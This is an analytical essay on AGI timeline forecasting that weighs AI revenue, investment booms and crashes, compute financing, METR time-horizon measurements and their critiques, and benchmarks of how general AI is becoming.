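Some of the respondents' reasons are open to criticism. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That is weak evidence about an economy with machines that surpass people at most tasks, because no developed economy has ever had them. Coey's complaint that economists treat production bottlenecks as serious constraints also applies. Bottlenecks exist today, but a scenario in which AI surpasses people at physical as well as mental work removes many of them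 by assumption. The forecasts may partly reflect respondents' reluctance to imagine a future they thought improbable.

More discussion may not settle the disagreement between economists and technologists. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they started with. Economists start from more than a century of American growth near 2% a year, while AI researchers start from models that gain new abilities every year.

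### Why growth can lag behind ability

Growth figures in 2026 gave little sign of an AI revolution. American GDP grew at a yearly rate of 2.2% in the second quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America expected AI to prove more powerful than electricity or the internet, but put its effect so far at 0.1%. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) noted that American productivity rose only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, on a measure that excludes gains from working people and machines harder. He thinks AI may not match even the productivity surge of the internet era.

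Market and growth figures are useful facts about the economy but poor evidence of how close AGI is. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $131 billion, which would be less than half a percent of American GDP even if all of it came from Americans. Firms also pay for AI before they benefit from it. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected companies to shift spending towards data centres and computing first, with little effect on GDP until productivity improved.

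If a developer finished a model in November that could do any office job, that year's GDP would hardly change. The next year, firms would be testing the model, negotiating contracts and deciding who was responsible for its mistakes. It might spread much faster than electric motors did, because it could help install itself, but hospitals would still need approval for new treatments and builders would still have to pour concrete. Growth would probably look ordinary just before AGI, so ordinary growth does not show that AGI is far off.

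This is why transformative AI, if we define it by growth, could arrive much later than AGI. A forecaster could consistently expect AGI in 2029 and an economy growing by 10% a year only in the 2040s, or never. A modest effect on growth would further weaken the interest-rate test. Suppose investors give AGI a 25% chance, but expect it to raise growth only to 4.5%, starting in ten years. On the same assumptions as before, the return they require on a thirty-year bond rises from 3% to 3.3%, and ordinary movements in interest rates would hide that change.

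## How far should a boom move a forecast?

Weak evidence should still move a forecast a little. To work out how far, a forecaster has to guess how likely an AI boom would be if AGI were near, and how likely it would be if AGI were not. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a boom if AGI is near divided by the chance of one if it isn't. The forecaster multiplies the old odds of AGI by this ratio:

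$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{boom} \mid \text{AGI near})}{P(\text{boom} \mid \text{AGI not near})}$$

Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which is odds of one to three. They think a boom is 90% likely if AGI is that close and 45% likely if it isn't. Seeing a boom would then double the odds to two to three, or 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 45%. Someone impressed by how much advertisers have paid for click prediction might think a boom 80% likely even if AGI is far off. In that case, the same boom would raise the 25% to only about 27%.

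The absence of a boom would have moved the forecast further. On the original numbers, the chance of seeing no boom is 10% if AGI is near and 55% if it isn't, so the forecast would fall from 25% to about 6%. This forecaster initially gives a boom a 56% chance, and the two possible changes have to balance, so a 56% chance of gaining 15 points cancels out a 44% chance of losing 19. In general, people who confidently expect to see something should hardly change their minds when they see it.

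The size of the boom matters too. Narrow AI could plausibly earn $100 billion a year, but $10 trillion by 2029, the top of the range in Thomas Larsen's argument, would be very hard to explain without AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo's test for 2026 was whether AI revenue grew at least fourfold. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate had already grown 4.4-fold by the end of October, so by that standard the year's sales support shorter timelines. They are weaker evidence for anyone who already expected 2025's 4.7-fold growth to continue.

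Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that AGI is near, compares AI investment to chess. If computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI. But IBM's Deep Blue could play it in 1996, and thirty years later there was still no AGI. Bouchard argues that a lack of investment would likewise be evidence against imminent AGI, but that a boom doesn't show AGI is near. Optimistic analysts expect AI to help with spreadsheets, shopping and customer service, and Bouchard has not seen them treat AGI as a serious consideration.

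The comparison is good, but a lack of financial success would prove less than it suggests. An AGI must be able to play chess but doesn't have to earn money, and a developer could build one before selling it to anyone. The analysts' silence is even weaker evidence, because they have no practice at predicting AGI.

### Patel's missing trillions

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) used low revenue as evidence against imminent AGI. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argued that firms would gladly spend trillions on AI that could do their work. He said AI developers' revenue was ten thousand times too low for AI to be that capable. That seems exaggerated, because OpenAI and Anthropic were together approaching $30 billion a year, about a thousandth of $30 trillion. By October 2026 the gap had narrowed to roughly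 230-fold.

Patel thought AI developers earned so little because their models couldn't do the work, and he dismissed slow adoption as "cope". Companies hire people all the time, and he thought a true AGI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy a model that had already done the job well instead of risking a bad hire.

This is a convincing argument that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It is less convincing about the next few years, since a model with the missing abilities could appear suddenly, and its sales would come only afterwards. Patel expected AGI within "the next decade or two". He also expected developers to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without it, so a boom of that size should hardly have changed his forecast.

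Other evidence did change Patel's forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would probably have said it was at least most of a decade away. One reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of AI.

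Another was mathematics, where AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but by 2026 had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel thinks AI research is well suited to the same persistent trial and error, because developers care much more about whether a method measurably works than about why it works.

He still doesn't think today's models are general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now expects AI with a narrow skill at research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In December 2025 he called a similar idea "super implausible", because a system that couldn't learn as a child does would have to discover how to build one that could.

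If he is now right, the missing trillions are much weaker evidence against AGI being near, because AI researchers might produce AGI before most industries had bought much AI. Suppose this possibility lowers the chance of a boom before AGI from 90% to 60%, while the chance of a boom without AGI stays at 45%. A boom would then raise a forecast of 25% to only 31%, and the absence of one would lower it to 20%.

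The price of computing power might be better evidence than sales. Todd estimates that one H100, an Nvidia chip that rented for about $2 an hour in early 2026, could run about ten AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If each could fully replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, a firm could afford up to $500 an hour for the chip. Rents anywhere near that would be very surprising without something close to AGI. Demand for coding tools could explain the 30% rise that Todd noted in early 2026.

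### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster tests a new model, finds that it is much better at coding, and raises the chance of AGI from 25% to 40%. A month later the developer reports record sales. If those sales are about what anyone would expect from a model that codes so well, they add nothing. In symbols, where *C* is the ability the forecaster has already measured,

$$\frac{P(\text{sales} \mid C, \text{AGI near})}{P(\text{sales} \mid C, \text{AGI not near})} = 1$$

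Doubling the odds again would take the forecast to 57%, and the forecaster would have counted one improvement twice.

Forecasters can just as easily count old news twice. Someone who settled on 25% in December 2026 had presumably already heard about the AI boom and shouldn't raise the number again because of it. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time* about reactions to METR's estimate. He thinks many people who shortened their timelines that November were making up for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. The estimate contained much less new information for anyone who had believed the companies.

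The AI Futures Project largely avoids the problem by treating revenue as a substitute for other measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted alternatives to the length of coding tasks because nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. All three of the group's methods estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, so adding revenue can move the forecast later as well as earlier.

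Revenue does add information when it shows that a model is more or less useful than the tests suggested. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel's point was that jobs consist of hundreds of small tasks like this. Building a separate training process for each one would cost more than it saved. A model could therefore score very well on an image benchmark and still be of little use to the biologist, and poor sales to laboratories would be a sign of that.

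Records of real use can show the same gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A developer could make a large advance towards AGI with little effect on sales if existing models are already good enough for almost all normal business uses. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that they are, and report that spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. A forecaster who has already measured ability should therefore respond only to sales that are surprisingly high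 or low, and only after considering whether prices, competition or a wave of new customers could explain them.

### Revenue pays for computing power

A boom can also bring AGI closer without being evidence that it was already close. If donations to a medical charity double, the charity can pay for more trials of a cancer drug, but the donations are no evidence that the drug works. Similarly, AI developers spend their revenue on computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue. You and Bye call this the compute feedback loop.

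Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much the computing power matters. They measure progress by the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. More computing power helps in two ways in their model. Developers can train bigger models, and researchers can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. They conclude that

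$$\frac{\text{future growth in task length}}{\text{past growth in task length}} = \frac{\text{future growth in computing power}}{\text{past growth in computing power}}$$

where growth means doublings per year. From 2019 to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months. If computing power had grown at half the rate, task length would have doubled only every fourteen months.

To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms but use different amounts of computing power. Task length rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts, though the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

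They then applied their formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years.

These dates depend on the assumption that a shortage of computing power, not of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. AI that does research could then speed up the search only if it had more chips for experiments. METR's later finding that AI is already accelerating Anthropic's progress weakens this assumption but does not refute it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably drove part of that acceleration. To that extent, faster research still depends on somebody paying for the chips.

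Current AI revenue covers only part of what the industry spends on infrastructure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Even if all of that revenue went into infrastructure, it would pay for only about half.

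The rest has to come from the technology companies' other businesses or from investors and lenders. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that most of the largest American cloud companies spent more cash in 2026 than their operations brought in, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). They are increasingly borrowing the difference. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB also counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on big technology companies' balance sheets. Today's sales therefore matter partly because lenders take them as a sign of much larger sales to come.

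The industry also funds some of the demand itself. Nvidia has invested in companies that buy its chips and has backed loans for their data centres. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says such circular financing makes it hard to gauge how much demand there really is. Sales that depend on a supplier's money are weaker evidence that AI is useful, though the chips sold can still train better models.

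Both money and public opposition constrain a boom. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause on building. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that continued scaling would take trillions of dollars after 2030, so progress would slow sharply if AGI had not arrived by then. On this view, a boom raises the chance of AGI mostly during the years of rapid building.

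MacCarthy and Klaus think OpenAI and Anthropic are trapped in a wasteful race to train better models and should use more of their computing power to serve customers. If the companies did that, their revenue might keep rising while progress towards AGI slowed. A developer that instead took chips away from customers to speed up its research would lose sales but might reach AGI sooner.

### What a crash would change

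AI shares fell heavily between October and December 2026. In early November the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% as investors sold AI shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Later that month the Nasdaq fell by 10% in a week, its worst week since 2020, even though Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Croucher suggests that investors were judging how companies finance AI more than the technology itself.

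The likelihood ratio also applies to a crash. If a crash is 30% likely when AGI is near and 40% likely when it isn't, seeing one lowers the probability that AGI is near from 25% to 20%. Even that change may be too large for this particular fall. High interest rates, hostility to data centres and the temporary resignation of Nvidia's chief executive all contributed, and any of them could have hurt AI shares whether or not AGI was near.

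The fall in share prices also did not change the most direct evidence about timelines, such as models' coding ability and AI's mathematical proofs. METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic on November 5, the same day the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts because of METR's estimate.

A crash could still delay AGI by cutting off money for computing power. *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (Pretentious Penguin, 2026) raises the possibility that superintelligence might be one to five years away if investment continued, but that investors might refuse to pay for the computing power it needs. This is plausible, but a fall in share prices alone would not be enough. Companies can keep running the chips they have, and can buy more as long as they have income or can borrow. Anthropic completed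 the largest stock market flotation in history during the Nasdaq's worst week.

A credit crisis would be more serious. After the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, although demand eventually grew enough to use the networks. AI chips would probably lose value faster than cables, because much better chips come out every few years. Croucher recommends watching companies' spending plans, their cash flow and how much extra interest lenders demand from them.

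If lenders pulled back and computing power grew at half its previous rate from the start of 2028, progress otherwise expected by the end of 2029 would take until the end of 2031, according to Whitfill and colleagues' formula. Progress expected in 2027 would not be delayed. A crash should therefore reduce the chance of AGI in 2029 or 2030 more than the chance of AGI in 2027, when developers will mostly be using chips already installed or ordered.

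## Does the growing length of tasks AI can do bear on timelines?

Forecasters can judge what AI can do from direct tests instead of inferring it from sales. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, gives models tasks and records which ones they finish. It summarises the results as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes.

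Time horizons are more direct evidence about AGI than revenue is, because they measure a model's ability before it is widely adopted. METR can test a model within a few weeks, before most firms have decided whether to buy it. Time horizons also partly reflect how difficult the tasks are, whereas a company can earn billions from many easy tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. One of the longest tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast, takes eight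 hours.

Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that a few very slow people do not distort much. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software tools much as a programmer would. A computer scored the results, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

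$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86 should succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

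A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A truly long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

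### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January, using 228 tasks, with about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as in the previous version. The new doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

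Part of that change came from the new tasks rather than the models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. But growth in recent years was also faster on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
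| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a work week | |

The last row comes from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used them to update METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same rate that the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had suggested.

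This growth surprised even well-informed forecasters. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. A result well above an explicit forecast is a good reason to shorten a timeline, at least for coding.

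The recent acceleration might still be temporary. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, until it used about as much computing power as the older kind of training. Growth would then return to its earlier pace, with the trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, when Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the newest models. But the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026, so the acceleration has lasted longer than the argument implied.

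The length of tasks AI can do has grown without a sudden leap. Greenblatt (2025) had thought it might reach eight hours by August 2025 if reinforcement learning scaled very well, but it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he estimated that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024.

### From sixteen hours to a work year

If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *T* months, the time it takes to reach a longer horizon *H\** is

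$$t = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

A full-time work year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. Getting there would take about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it will reach a work year in March 2028, after two years. If it doubles every seven months, it will take four years and get there in spring 2030.

Uncertainty about the starting point has a fairly small effect on the projected date. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range, but starting from the bottom instead of the top delays reaching a horizon of one work year by about nine months at the faster pace and 19 months at the slower one. Requiring an 80% success rate makes the horizon five times shorter, which adds another eight months at the faster pace or 16 at the slower one.

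The trend is well ahead of Kwa and colleagues' projection. They used simple extrapolation to project that horizons would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Horizons that double every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026 would reach that length in summer 2027.

All of these dates concern tasks like METR's, and the main dispute is about how much those tasks have in common with real work.

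### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks come with full instructions and have results that a computer can check. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Time horizons may therefore have grown fastest on the tasks that were easiest to train models for.

Kwa and colleagues checked their own data for this problem by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. That is somewhat reassuring, but a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic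 tests.

The November update tried to measure some of the hard-to-check work that was missing. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are only a few of these tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

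Ramez Naam's comparison with real use inside AI companies is a more serious challenge. According to figures Faisal quotes, the horizon at an 80% success rate for tasks employees gave their models was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam puts the gap between benchmark and real work at 33-fold for OpenAI. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, dates based on METR's chart will be too early by a growing margin.

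But four months is a short time, and Naam's data include very little from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Naam discusses another objection, that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as written, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The internal figures could then be very low even if the model was good at the tasks that were possible.

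### Are the human times right?

The experts who attempted METR's tasks were new to them, as a newly hired contractor would be. When METR used some repairs from its own software projects as tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times. Horizons would therefore be several times shorter if they were measured against experienced staff. A model with a 16-hour horizon might manage only what a maintainer does in one to three hours.

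Nathan Witkin argues more broadly that METR's human times are unreliable because its sample of people is small and unrepresentative. This is a fair criticism of any particular horizon, especially a long one. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In the November task set, most of the human times are estimates.

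Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

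This check does not rule out a bias that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Running out of long tasks

A test cannot measure a model well once the model passes nearly everything in it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 of its test as nearly saturated a month after its release. Lee, a technology journalist, wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

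Because there are few tasks at the top of the range, a small change in results produces a large change in the horizon. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most when it was written, so succeeding at one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had openly trained its coding models for such work. The post argues that because developers have commercial reasons to train for these skills, the chart is a poor guide to skills they neglect. It does not accuse developers of trying to improve their position on the chart.

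The new tasks partly solve this problem because the longest are much longer than before, but the estimates are still imprecise. A forecaster can be fairly confident that horizons were much longer in late 2026 than a year earlier, but much less confident that GPT-6 Astra's was 40 hours rather than 20 or 80.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, longstanding critics of claims about AI progress, doubt that it makes sense to put all these tasks on one scale of human time. A person needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, while a computer needs almost no time. Yet engineers took decades to build machines that could recognise a friend's voice, which people do instantly. The time a task takes people is therefore not a general measure of how hard it is for AI.

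The time a task takes humans is a better guide to AI success within METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that it explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of about two hours and always failed at others, so success also depends on other features of the task. A horizon summarises a particular set of tasks and would be different for another set.

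In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

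This makes some earlier progress look less impressive. GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of about an hour. Much of that growth was therefore below 30 minutes, where it was easiest. Later progress can't be explained away like this, because every leading model since early 2025 has had a horizon above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to the one METR assumes.

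### Results on other tasks

Horizons also grow exponentially on other sets of tasks, though the lengths and growth rates differ. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where the horizon doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's estimate for that Claude model was about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repairs to widely used open-source software. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks, which would make growth look faster than it was.

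These results make it unlikely that METR's trend is due only to its choice of tasks. But they are not independent of one another, because they all come from tasks that involve computing and are easy to score.

On very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found far longer horizons than METR's. One likely reason is that an agent can run the tests itself, see what is wrong and try again hundreds of times. A project that would take a team months then becomes a long series of small corrections. This is strong evidence that AI can already do some enormous pieces of work. It also partly supports the critics, because if a model's horizon varies that much within software depending on how easy the result is to check, no single number describes how long a task AI can do.

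### What horizon would be enough?

Even a perfect measurement of horizons would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what horizon AGI requires. Nobody knows the required horizon for the much narrower Automated Coder either, which is a system a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo used to estimate that this milestone required a horizon of three years, but in April 2026 he reduced his estimate to one year. This change alone makes the projected date about six months earlier at the current pace, or about 11 months earlier if horizons double every seven months.

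The dates below start from a task length of 40 hours in November 2026 and assume that growth continues at a constant rate. The possible requirements are illustrations.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | summer 2027 | early 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | summer 2028 | early 2030 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | early 2029 | early 2031 |
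| Ten years (20,000 hours) | summer 2029 | early 2032 |

There is a reasonable case that a one-year time horizon is enough for an Automated Coder, since few programming tasks take one person longer than that, and managers can usually divide the ones that do. But METR's work year measures how much someone new to the code can do in a year. If experienced staff work 5 to 18 times as fast on code they know, they would finish the same job in about three to ten weeks. An Automated Coder has to replace those staff and match what they have learned about the company's software over several years. An AI might learn this by reading the code and the records of old decisions, but some of it was never written down.

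Perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. If an AI were at least as good as human experts on projects of every length, there might be no length at which it failed half the time, which would make its horizon infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so either AI can replace programmers while it is still worse than they are at very long projects, which seems plausible because it is fast and cheap, or its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. In 2025, METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. Growth has become faster since then. That could be the start of a hyperbolic curve or a change from one steady pace to another, and the estimates for the longest tasks are too rough to tell which.

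At the faster pace, requiring a horizon of ten years instead of one month delays the date by only about two years. But our ignorance of the required horizon matters more than this small delay suggests, because the calculation assumes that a long enough horizon on METR's kind of task would be sufficient. In November, the models that could finish a week's worth of programming still could not design an evaluation that METR wanted to use. If they lack the judgement to decide what is worth building, being able to write programs twice as long may not give it to them.

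## Is AI becoming general, or useful in a few fields?

METR's tasks mostly involve computers, so they measure AI's progress in one field much better than they measure how many fields it can handle. An AI company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year from a few professions, but AGI has to do virtually all cognitive work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from sectors that can make very profitable use of the best models. Its benchmark therefore covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and software, and leaves out government, insurance and real estate. Even in those eleven fields, the best model scored only 12% in November 2026.

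Revenue is a sum, so success in any field adds to it. Generality is more like a minimum. If *r*ᵢ is what AI earns in field *i*, and *a*ᵢ is its ability there relative to a capable person's, then

$$R = \sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{but AGI needs } a_i \geq 1 \text{ for virtually every } i$$

Suppose there are a hundred kinds of cognitive work, AI does five of them well, and companies earn $100 billion a year from each of those five. The industry takes in $500 billion a year, but AI still can't do the other 95. Sales in those five could double without any progress on the rest.

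A better test is to list the kinds of work AI still fails at and see whether the list gets shorter. Writing the list in advance helps, because otherwise sceptics can add new failures as old ones disappear, and enthusiasts can stop mentioning those that remain.

### Which paid work still fails

The closest thing to a fixed list is the 240 freelance projects that *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used to test AI agents. The researchers bought most of them from professionals on Upwork, a freelancing website. The work includes 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

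An agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer started with. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if they think a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise came from a better set-up. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But Opus 4.8 had nearly the same set-up, with a $50 budget, and succeeded on only 8.3%, so Fable 5 was probably also much more capable than earlier models.

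A score of 15.8% is not strong evidence that AI will need decades to complete the rest. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in nine months. If they rose by the same factor in each of the next two nine-month periods, the success rate would be 58% in April 2027 and 91% in January 2028. Two results are far too few to establish a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder, but success rates can change quickly once they are no longer near zero.

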